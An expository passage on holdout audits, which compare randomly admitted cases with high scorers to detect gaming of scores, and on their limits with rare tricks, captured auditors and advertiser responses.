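A holdout audit can reveal gaming even when nobody knows how the score is being gamed. If high scorers used to outperform randomly admitted people by 20 points and now outperform them by 5, the score has lost most of its predictive value, whether applicants lied, used a chatbot or memorised the test. The decline over time also helps to distinguish gaming from ordinary error, which would have been there from the start. If scores and results both rise, people are probably improving.

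A holdout audit could detect that cover letters no longer predict good work, but an employer would still have to find out why. A change in the job or the economy can also weaken a score, so a shrinking gap doesn't prove gaming. The audit also doesn't show who is responsible for any gaming or whether they broke a rule.

Holdout audits mostly fail to detect rare tricks. If one tax return in 1,000 uses a new dodge, a random sample of 1,500 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none, and one or two cases would hardly stand out. Similarly, if 1 per cent of job applications contain hidden text in the résumé, 350 randomly admitted applicants would include three or four who used it, too few to draw conclusions from. Comparing the visible page with the text in the file is a much better way to find hidden text.

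An audit also misses any trick that fools the auditors, such as hiding income that no examiner can trace. It fails, too, if the people gaming the system run it. If Colombia's local officials had re-interviewed a random sample of families, the officials who invented the first set of answers could have invented the second, so the auditors would have had to be independent of them.

Hohnhold and colleagues note that their experiments, which compare groups of users, can't capture how advertisers respond. Advertisers deal with the whole site, so any change they make reaches both groups. The same happens when authors adapt to a new feed ranking.

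Finally, an audit of accuracy doesn't measure wasted effort. If everyone inflated their score equally, as the borrowers do in the refitting example, the audit would show no problem.
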